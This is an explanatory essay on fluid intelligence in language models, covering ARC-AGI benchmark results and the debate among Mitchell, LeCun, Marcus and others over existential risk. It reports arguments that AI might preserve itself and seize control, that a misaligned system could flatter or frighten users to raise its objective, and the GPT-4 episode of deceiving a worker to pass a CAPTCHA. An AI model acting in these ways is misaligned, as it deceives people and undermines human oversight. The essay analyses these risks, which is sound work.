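# What the dispute over fluid intelligence in language models means for arguments about AI risk

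## What is fluid intelligence, and what do tests show about language models?

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new kinds of problems. Psychologists distinguish it from crystallized intelligence, the skill and knowledge a person has built up from earlier examples. Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction in the 1940s. A chess master uses crystallized intelligence to recall a known endgame, but needs fluid intelligence to play a game with unfamiliar pieces.

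Researchers now disagree about how this distinction applies to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason or act. Some think LLMs mostly recombine material from their training data, while others think they can now handle problems that are really new to them. The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have each cited the limits of LLMs when discussing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

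### Skill and intelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to ranking machines by their skill at particular tasks. Skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice, so a developer with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill, and the score is then little guide to how well the system generalizes to cases that differ from those in training. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Roughly, it is the amount of generalization each task within some scope required, divided by the sum of the built-in knowledge and the experience the system used. Two programs that play a game equally well can therefore differ enormously in intelligence if one needed ten practice rounds and the other ten million.

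In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, one speaker fairly objects that the broad everyday notion of intelligence probably does not reduce to any one sort of efficiency. The speaker grants that such efficiency is at least a manifestation of intelligence, and the dispute over LLMs requires only that claim.

Chollet describes an LLM as a store of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves the program that fits it best, and the model applies that program to the input. Such a system can be very useful and can blend similar programs, but it has nothing to retrieve when a problem needs a program unlike any in the store. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, takes the same view of plain LLMs in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scaling, which means adding computing power and data while leaving the design largely unchanged, did little to improve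 their scores on Chollet's test. The foundation says the first signs of fluid intelligence appeared in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

### What a new problem looks like

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Mitchell's *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes its tasks as visual analogies. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a before and an after, and must transform another grid in the same way. The invented example below uses digits for colours and dots for empty cells.

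```
          Pair 1         Pair 2         Pair 3         Test

Before    . . . . 4      3 3 3 . .      . . . . .      8 . . . .
          . 2 2 2 .      3 . 3 . .      5 5 5 5 .      . 7 7 7 7
          . 2 . 2 .      3 3 3 . .      5 . . 5 .      . 7 . . 7
          . 2 2 2 .      . . . . .      5 5 5 5 .      . 7 . . 7
          . . . . .      . 1 . . .      . . . 6 .      . 7 7 7 7

After     . . . . .      3 3 3 . .      . . . . .
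          . 2 2 2 .      3 1 3 . .      5 5 5 5 .          ?
          . 2 4 2 .      3 3 3 . .      5 6 6 5 .
          . 2 2 2 .      . . . . .      5 5 5 5 .
          . . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
```

In every pair, the loose cell's colour fills the hole inside the ring and the loose cell vanishes, so the answer to the test has four 8s inside the ring of 7s. The rule "move the loose cell to the centre of the grid" fits pair 1 but not pair 2, where the 1 lands off-centre, inside the ring of 3s. "Move the loose cell into the ring" fits both of those pairs but fails on pair 3, where a single 6 turns into two.

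Solving this puzzle takes no knowledge beyond the notions of an object and of inside and outside, which Chollet counts among the priors that people have more or less from birth. Only the combination is new, and how new it is depends on what the solver has seen before. The puzzle is routine for a system that has trained on ten thousand puzzles about filling rings. Most of the difficulty in interpreting the scores comes from this dependence on prior training.

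### The record

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2023 | GPT-4 | near zero |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard setup, 99.9% adapted |
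| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard setup, 100% adapted |

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored roughly 20% by brute-force search over hand-written operations. An entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from the puzzle it is solving. The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, after o3's result. It uses the same kind of grid but longer chains of rules, and people need about 300 seconds per task instead of 30.

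ARC-AGI-3 changed the format to interactive games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid, a few controls and no instructions, and has to learn how the game works and what counts as winning by playing it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means only that every game met this threshold.

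Scores depend on how many actions a model takes as well as whether it finishes a level. If a strong human tester needed *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needed *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human score. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation ends a run at about five times the number of actions a person typically takes. In a five-level game, a model that finished only the first level, as slowly as the rules allow, would score about 0.3%. The launch scores of 0.1% to 0.5% therefore mean that the models made very little progress through the games.

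Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low for a while. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. About a month later, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of 1.5%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% followed on 3 September.

Near-zero scores on a new version of the benchmark are weaker evidence about models' general abilities than they seem, because the designers look for tasks that current systems fail. The foundation's report on its previous competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". How quickly scores then rise is more informative, provided they rise for the right reason.

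### Why the scores do not settle the matter

Astra's two September scores differ because of scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that OpenAI declared the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the strength of the 99.9% score. The same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes down, while the adapted setup behind the higher score also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. The setup affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, well above its best standard result.

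Some scaffolding inflates a score. The foundation found that Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it scaffolding designed with similar games in mind, but stayed at 0% on another game with the same scaffolding. The improvement came from the researchers' intelligence, not the model's. Memory, however, gives the model no hints about any game, and nobody who uses an agent for serious work would make it forget its own reasoning after each move. For questions about risk, the adapted score is probably the better guide, though it describes the model together with its software.

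Astra cost far more per game than the human testers. The standard run cost $26,098 for the 55 games in the set, or about $475 a game, and the best adapted run cost about $340 a game. Human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished. But Astra needed fewer actions. On the adapted setup, it used fewer than the median tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is the kind of efficiency Chollet asked for, but the count includes only experience inside the game and omits all of the model's training, which is a large omission.

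There is evidence that training had included the earlier tests. When the foundation ran Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, the prompt contained grids of integers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour key. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could exploit such familiarity, on purpose or not. A model generates new puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this process can produce millions of examples, which leave the model little to work out during the test. This is a newer form of the problem Chollet described, in which more training data raises a system's skill without making it more intelligent. *PotARCin* (2026) examines a similar concern about ARC-AGI-1 by testing whether a model that produces the right grid has learned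 a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

ARC Prize's results for smaller models also fit the suspicion. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. These models may have been trained on grid puzzles and gained skills that don't carry over to other formats. Or exploring an unknown game may be a separate ability that requires a larger model. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but they show that a model can do nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-1 and still fail almost completely in a new format.

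Astra's result is harder to explain away in this way, because ARC Prize built the private games to differ from the public ones. The foundation regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalization but declines to call it AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also found the model impressive, but said that the key question of how robust the ability is remained open.

### Proofs of open problems

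The mathematics of autumn 2026 is better evidence of novelty than any puzzle score, because a model cannot have memorized the proof of an open problem. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) counted them among the biggest events in the history of mathematics. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard, and so presumably beyond any fast algorithm. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The code, a way of encoding information redundantly, was neither of the two she would have expected. She also found the paper close to unreadable without AI help. Another result answered a question about quantum circuits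 that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Days later, OpenAI proved that the exponent governing how many steps it takes to multiply large matrices is exactly 9/4. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a lower bound of this sort to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in his field.

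Simple retrieval does not produce results like these. A defender of Chollet's picture can reply that a long search can, if a checker rejects the failures. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had already described reasoning models as strongest in fields where they have broad knowledge and exact feedback on correctness, and mathematics offers both. This is a reasonable explanation of the success, but it concedes that recombination with checking can yield a construction that surprised a longtime specialist. "It only recombines" then no longer describes a limit on what LLMs can find in mathematics. Any limit would have to lie in reliability or in problems where no checker exists.

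Marcus looks for it in the first of these places. In September he suspected that Astra, like other recent models, would do best in domains where answers can be verified and would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Generalization is shallow when small changes break it, and the proofs show little about reliability because a proof has to be found only once. A model that failed a hundred times before it succeeded, and would fail again on a slightly altered problem, would still have proved the theorem.

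### Where the doubts meet the argument for risk

The common argument for existential risk from AI has three steps: people build very capable AI, its goals differ from theirs, and they cannot stop it. The result is takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse.

Doubts about generalization bear first on whether and when people build such AI. If LLMs acquire new skills only through masses of examples, scaling them will not be enough, and step one has to wait for a different design. For most purposes, that is a claim about when such AI will be built, since Chollet's definition allows for fluid machines, and his tests would be pointless if it didn't. The timing has also been hard to predict from test scores, as Astra's result came about four months after the ARC-AGI-3 scores of May 2026, which could have been taken as a sign of a long wait. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*,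 Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists said they would panic once AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems. He complains that people now respond to each such event by naming a later one as the threshold. The complaint is fair against sceptics who move a threshold after the fact, but less fair to ARC Prize, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

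The claim that an AI's goals would differ from ours is largely independent of the dispute over fluid intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but still has great difficulty working out what its user wanted.

Fluid intelligence also matters to whether people could stop a hostile AI. People who notice that a system is working against them will cut its access, feed it false information, or try something that appears in no training text. A system that only fetches and applies stored programs could be a superb hacker and still fail against these responses, because its opponents would keep changing the problem. ARC-AGI-3 offers little evidence about how a system would cope with this, because its games have fixed rules and nothing in them moves until the player does. A perfect score would be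 better evidence about step one than about step three, where the other side improvises.

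## How do Mitchell, LeCun and Marcus argue from weak generalization to their views on existential risk?

Mitchell, LeCun and Marcus all think that LLMs generalize badly, but in 2023 they publicly drew different conclusions from this about existential risk. Mitchell thought AI posed no existential threat in any future she could foresee. LeCun thought LLMs were unsafe but would be obsolete before that mattered. Marcus thought unreliable AI was already dangerous, though perhaps not to human survival.

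Many specialists share Mitchell, LeCun and Marcus's starting point. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question covered only scaling, so the answers don't indicate how soon another approach might succeed. The researchers also answered more than a year before Astra's results.

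### The Munk Debate

Mitchell and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, argued for it. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts.

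Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have driven species extinct as a by-product of clearing rainforest. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient AI to do it. Or people might be outcompeted, even if nobody builds a hostile machine. Companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge would fall behind those that hand decisions to machines, until people were neither in control nor needed.

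Bengio said that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself, because it has to survive to achieve anything, and that self-preservation gives it a reason to control its surroundings, including people. He added that it is very hard to get a machine to do what its makers intend, because whatever they write down will differ somewhat from what they meant.

Bengio said GPT-4 wasn't dangerous by itself and lacked the deliberate reasoning people do before acting. He thought researchers might find the missing ingredients in a few years or in a few decades, and he would have worried even if it took twenty years, given how slowly governments had acted on climate change. So the two sides largely agreed about the weaknesses of the LLMs of 2023 but disagreed about what those weaknesses implied.

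### Mitchell: nothing of the kind is in sight

Mitchell's case, as she put it to Griffiths, comes to this:

1. LLMs learn passively from text, so they lack the knowledge that people gain by acting in the world.
2. LLMs have no desires and no agency of their own. They are tools.
3. There is no evidence that AI will soon be capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life.
4. Anyone who tried to destroy humanity with AI would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology.
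5. Therefore AI is not an existential threat.

Mitchell limited her conclusion to the foreseeable future and said she could not possibly answer for AI 500 years from now. Because the motion set no time frame, the two sides could seem to disagree more than they did.

Only the claim about missing experience concerns generalization, and Mitchell's forecast depends heavily on it. When Griffiths described a world in which people gradually hand all their decisions to machines, she replied that AI would not become capable enough for that in the near future. She gave no separate reason to think people would refuse to hand over their decisions if it did.

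The claim that LLMs have no desires is of a different sort, and it gives less reason to dismiss existential risk than it appears to. A chess program has no desires either, but it can still beat a human player. Bengio's argument depends on a system pursuing some goal competently, and a user can supply the goal.

Mitchell's appeal to resilience also depends partly on fluid intelligence, though it looks independent of the rest of her argument. She considered misuse by bad actors the only plausible route to catastrophe, and doubted that AI would give them a powerful enough new weapon. But layers of protection stop only attackers who can't find a way round them, so how well they hold depends partly on how inventive the attacker's AI is.

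Mitchell has another argument, which she had already used on a Munk podcast with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's research centre, CHAI, announced the episode in February 2021 in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). The motion called the quest for "true AI" one of the great existential risks of our time. According to Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*, the critics held that AI is nowhere close to the human talent for understanding and generalization.

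According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a blog post about the episode, Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by an incomplete instruction. A machine that burned all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, she argued, and nobody should call it superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could have harmful goals as easily as beneficial ones, and that it seems very hard to capture what people value in a single objective written in advance.

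Mitchell repeated the argument in Toronto. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, she said it was a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks common sense. The argument is that a machine without common sense is too limited to be a threat, while one that has it will know that nobody wanted the catastrophe.

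Both halves of this argument are open to doubt. A machine can know what people wanted without being motivated to do it. A commenter on the blog post compares this to a grown child who learns what their parents wanted them to want but keeps their own wishes. A machine might also lack common sense about our wishes but be very capable at other things. GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble working out what its user wanted is a mild example of this.

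Mitchell has since become one of the main writers on this unevenness. In her essay *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, but that this doesn't hold for AI. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such distractions.

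This is good evidence of shallow generalization in the models they tested, which are now old. But it conflicts with the dilemma. If an AI's abilities are uneven, great skill at hacking or persuasion is little evidence that the system has common sense about human wishes. Mitchell could answer that such a system would fail in the open-ended world before it did anything irreversible. That may be right, but it is a claim about how much competence a takeover requires, which we can't settle by appealing to the word "intelligence".

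Mitchell's view of what LLMs can learn has softened. In 2023 she told Griffiths that she didn't think they could have the kind of knowledge people have. In March 2025, in a public conversation hosted by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (Narayanan and Mitchell, *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*), she called the importance of having a body "an intuition" for which she had no proof. She said that language-only models had surprised even her, and that a system without a body might reach the same abilities less efficiently. When they discussed "AI doomers", she agreed with Narayanan that people drawn to building AI tend to believe in its power already, and so naturally worry about existential threats. That may explain why the worry is common in the industry, but it isn't evidence that the worry is mistaken.

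Mitchell gives no verdict on existential risk in her 2026 essay. She still writes that LLMs have no desires of their own, and she is sympathetic to scholars who compare them to libraries, markets or the printing press and expect them to change society gradually, as a "normal technology". She complains that people regulate what they imagine. Those who picture an agent that might go "rogue" will ask for limits on computing power, while those who picture a tool will ask for something like the rules for medical devices. Whether a system will resist its operators depends on how it behaves, and calling it a library doesn't settle that, though she is surely right that metaphors affect policy. She ends by saying how hard it still is to understand these systems, which is a more cautious position than the one she took in Toronto.

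### LeCun: unsafe, and soon to be replaced

LeCun argues differently. He told Griffiths that engineers would build human-level AI deliberately and that it would not be an LLM.

1. Autoregressive LLMs, which write a text piece by piece, each piece predicted from those before it, lack components essential to human-level intelligence.
2. They are also "intrinsically unsafe", and scaling would not change that.
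3. Developers will therefore replace them with systems that are easier to control and that can reason and plan.
4. Engineers will develop those systems gradually and make them subservient, with no drive to dominate.
5. If safe systems prove impossible, nobody will build them.
6. Therefore AI is not an existential threat.

Weak generalization supports only the first claim in LeCun's argument, that LLMs won't be the design that reaches human level. It doesn't show that the design that replaces them will be safe. LeCun thinks LLMs are unsafe, but this isn't a warning as long as they generalize too weakly to reach human level. If he is wrong and they do reach it, then by his own account the most powerful machines in the world would be intrinsically unsafe, and his reassurance would apply only to a design that nobody is using.

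This gives some weight to a bet LeCun made in the same interview, that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years. The bet ends in June 2028, about eighteen months from now, and he looks likely to lose because the leading models are still LLMs. He was right that better systems would reason and plan, but developers got those abilities by training LLMs further. The resulting reasoning models still write autoregressively, which was the property LeCun named. A defender could say they differ enough from the GPT-4 of 2023 to count as its replacement, but LeCun expected the replacement to be more controllable as well as more capable.

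LeCun often compares AI safety to turbojet safety. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, but after decades of hard engineering, people now fly without worrying. On stage, according to Video Highlight, he proposed building a system about as smart as a mouse, making sure it behaves, and only then building something smarter. Tegmark objected that trial and error may work for weaker technologies but not for superhuman intelligence. With jets, engineers could study the wreckage and fix the next model. LeCun's plan also depends on a kind of generalization he didn't discuss, because good behaviour in the mouse-level system has to carry over to a system with abilities the first one lacked.

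LeCun had a design in mind for the subservient machines. Video Highlight describes it as "objective-driven" AI, in which a set of objectives and safety constraints governs everything the system does, and its designers build in emotions such as empathy. LeCun told Griffiths that it was a potential solution, that his team hadn't built it, and that "we don't know if it works".

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues that LeCun's proposed architecture has an unsolved technical alignment problem, and that anyone who built it would get human-level AIs pursuing their own interests with callous disregard for humanity. The problem may start with the system's objective. Programmers can't just type in "be subservient". They have to choose some quantity that the system will try to keep high or low, and that quantity has to track what people want even in situations the programmers never imagined.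 If they choose users' expressed satisfaction, for instance, the system can raise it by helping people, but also by flattering or frightening them. LeCun's proposal to build in empathy doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to invent a way to do it.

Byrnes's objection also undermines LeCun's reply about misuse. LeCun said that good people outnumber bad ones, have more money and will have more powerful AI, and gave the example of social networks using AI to take down terrorist propaganda. Byrnes points out that this defence requires powerful AIs that are reliably on the good side, which don't exist if nobody has solved the alignment problem.

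LeCun also argued that nobody will build dangerous AI, because people don't want dangerous machines and so there is no incentive to make them. He recalled that governments and companies gave up plans for nuclear-powered cars and rockets. Airline customers avoid aircraft that crash, but if an AI company loses control of a system, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from it. In a comment on the debate, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that, in economic terms, safety from existential risk is a common good, so we should expect companies to supply too little of it. Bengio made a similar point on stage with the example of fossil-fuel companies that hid the damage they were doing. LeCun's nuclear example shows that people sometimes give up a promising technology, but not that they do so reliably or when competitors are racing to build it.

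LeCun's later remarks are consistent with this view. Brookings quotes him as saying in 2024 that general intelligence would not arrive as an event and would take "years, maybe decades".

### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. Early figures put support at 61%, but the final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records the three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

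The swing is too small to mean much. Nobody has said how many people answered the email, but if 500 did, chance could have moved the figure by about four points in either direction even if nobody changed their mind. Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net change, and more people could have switched in opposite directions.

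*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) is the fullest written account of the debate. Karl von Wendt calls himself heavily biased towards taking the risk seriously, and his table of the four positions should be read with that in mind. It reduces Mitchell's views to phrases like "just science fiction", and it originally presented Bengio's figure of 10% to 50% as the probability of an existential risk. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and von Wendt corrected the entry. Bengio had got the figure from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. Another reader who had watched the debate thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points.

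Von Wendt points out that LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other. LeCun expected superhuman AI and thought engineers would keep it docile. Mitchell thought it was too remote to take seriously, and *Munk Debate on AI*, a post from October 2025, also notes that this doesn't seem to be LeCun's view. Someone who voted against the motion could have agreed with either of them. If LeCun is right about how near human-level AI is, Mitchell's main reason for not worrying no longer holds, and the case against the motion depends entirely on a design of LeCun's that hasn't been built.

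### Marcus: weak systems can do serious harm

Marcus was not on the stage in Toronto, and people who group him with Mitchell and LeCun often assume that he shares their conclusion. He agrees with LeCun that LLMs are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. From there he goes in the other direction, as Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, explained in March 2023:

1. LLMs are unreliable and are not close to general intelligence.
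2. Companies are nevertheless putting them into wide use and connecting them to other software and to people.
3. How much harm a system can do depends on its power and access more than on its intelligence.
4. Therefore current AI already poses serious risks, whether or not superintelligence is near.

Marcus treated weak generalization as a source of danger, which he called the risk of "Mediocre AI". To illustrate it, he wrote that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He also described a scenario in which terrorists' use of LLMs for propaganda and planning leads to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than covid-19. He had no idea how likely this was, and wrote that a 1% figure he had posted online was only a thought experiment, "but it's not 0%".

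Marcus cited one questionable piece of evidence, OpenAI's report that GPT-4 had tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Mitchell looked into the episode and told The Hub that a person had prompted the model through it, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in, because GPT-4 couldn't access the web. Brookings repeated the story in 2025 and said the researchers had given the model no guidance. If Mitchell is right, the episode is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Marcus's argument doesn't depend on it, because his main point was that companies were about to give such systems the access GPT-4 lacked.

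Marcus did think extinction unlikely. In June 2023 he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk", at least for the time being, because the scenarios were not very concrete. He worried more about building systems we can't control well, a danger he called "maybe not literally existential" (Jammot, 2023; also carried by the Taipei Times, 2023). He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the statement on extinction risk two months later (CGTN, 2023).

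Marcus discounted extinction because nobody had described a convincing way for it to happen, and rapid self-improvement because he saw no immediate prospect of it. He did not infer low risk from weak generalization. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he wrote that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer, disagreed about whether neural networks understand the world but were both "really, deeply worried about AI".

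Marcus's argument from unreliability does not extend to AI takeover. Unreliable systems cause accidents and help criminals, and in his worst cases people start the war or release the pathogen. But he also called LLMs a dress rehearsal for future systems that might be harder to control, and he framed the question of control in terms that don't depend on LLMs. In September 2026 he asked how robust Astra's abilities are, and either answer would give him reason to worry. If they are brittle, companies are giving brittle software far more access than GPT-4 ever had, and if they are robust, the future systems he described are closer.

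## If language models cannot generalize well, does the risk disappear?

If the sceptics are right and LLMs never learn to handle new kinds of problem well, LLMs are less likely to cause a catastrophe. But somebody could still build a dangerous system of another design. How much the overall risk falls depends on how soon that might happen and how dangerous that system would be.

### Which AI, and when

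Steven Byrnes, who criticized LeCun's safety proposal, is a sceptic about LLMs himself. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he asked what follows for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world radically, whatever its design. His argument, published in April 2023, runs roughly as follows:

1. People will eventually build transformative AI. The human brain shows that some algorithm can do what people do, and computers could run such an algorithm faster and in many copies.
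2. If LLMs can't become transformative AI, some other design will.
3. The weaknesses of LLMs give no reason to think that the other design will be safe.
4. Therefore doubts about LLMs bear on which AI arrives and when, and not on whether it will go well.

Byrnes gave two examples of writers who treated these questions as one. Venkatesh Rao argued that a language model trained on internet text won't become a powerful agent, though an AI with a robot body might, and he treated this as more or less enough to dismiss existential risk. Byrnes answered that people will then build AIs with robot bodies, and that Rao should have asked whether those would be dangerous. Sarah Constantin titled her post "Why I am not an AI doomer", even though she agreed that general AI would kill everyone by default and doubted only that it would come soon or from scaling LLMs.

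Mitchell, LeCun and Marcus don't deny the first step. But the argument includes no date, so it can't show that the danger is near. A danger 300 years away would still be a danger, but few people would change their work because of it.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction to the top of the post. He stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau", because it implied that LLMs would stop improving. He now compares them to the chess engine Stockfish, since each new version easily beats the one before but none will take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that transformative AI needs. Thane Ruthenis, another writer on alignment, had avoided the word for a similar reason in *A Bear Case* (2025), which predicted that progress would continue but have less and less to do with models getting generally smarter.

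The correction makes Byrnes's view easier to reconcile with the mathematics of autumn 2026, but also harder to test, since he can class any new success with chess. He did propose some tests in an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. One, which nobody can actually run, would seal millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. Byrnes doubts they would build science upon science as humanity did. A smaller, feasible test would be to spend a year inventing a strange programming language, keep it off the internet, and see whether an AI coding agent uses it as well as its inventor. Byrnes guessed that the agent would do worse, but wasn't certain. He also admitted that he would probably have underestimated what LLMs can now do if he had been forced to guess beforehand.

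### How soon could another design arrive?

Byrnes wrote in 2023 that 10 or 20 years is plenty of time for researchers to invent and scale up new techniques.

One of his arguments was that nobody should be 99% sure that AI is more than 30 years from some ability, because thirty years earlier deep learning had been an obscure corner of the field and people had boasted of home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. A critic who thinks LLMs lack causal reasoning or an intuitive grasp of physics should also remember that other researchers are already working on both.

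Byrnes also argued that 30 years is within the foreseeable future. People plan for retirement and for the climate of 2100. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, he wrote, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat.

The 99% is Byrnes's figure, and Mitchell never said how many years she counted as foreseeable. But her conclusion requires a lot of confidence. If transformative AI had only a 10% chance of arriving within 30 years, and a 20% chance of causing human extinction if it did, the risk of extinction would be 2%. Most people would want a government to take that risk seriously.

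In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become general AI. He then tries to estimate how long the missing advance will take, depending on how big it needs to be. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for an advance as big as the transformer is nine more years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so the median wait for an advance as big as deep learning is sixteen more years.

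His figures fit a simple formula. If *T* years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of another advance that size within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. For an advance the size of deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Mitchell doesn't state a horizon, but if we take it to be 30 years, the formula gives 77% for an advance the size of the transformer and 65% for one the size of deep learning. Even if the missing idea is as basic as the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that Alexander dates to 1967, the chance within 30 years is about one in three.

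This is a crude way to forecast. It uses only the age of the last breakthrough and assumes that the next one of the right size will be the one that was missing. If general AI needs three such ideas, the wait is longer. Alexander argues that growth in the number of researchers has made up for any loss of easy discoveries. He also expects a new idea to spread faster than the transformer did, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

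Alexander adds that AI companies have little reason to risk switching to a new design while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalled, he argues, they would spend a few confused months trying existing alternatives, then resume scaling with whichever one worked.

Some people are already working on alternatives to LLMs rather than waiting for progress to stall. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a growing number of entrepreneurs are working on "world models", which learn how a physical environment behaves. One of them, Louis Castricato, quit Brown University in his eighth year of studying LLMs because he thought the fundamental research was over. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found a company that builds world models, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it has $1.03 billion in funding.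 That is small compared with what companies spend on LLMs, but someone who argues that LLMs will stall can't easily claim that nobody is working on alternatives.

### An illustrative calculation

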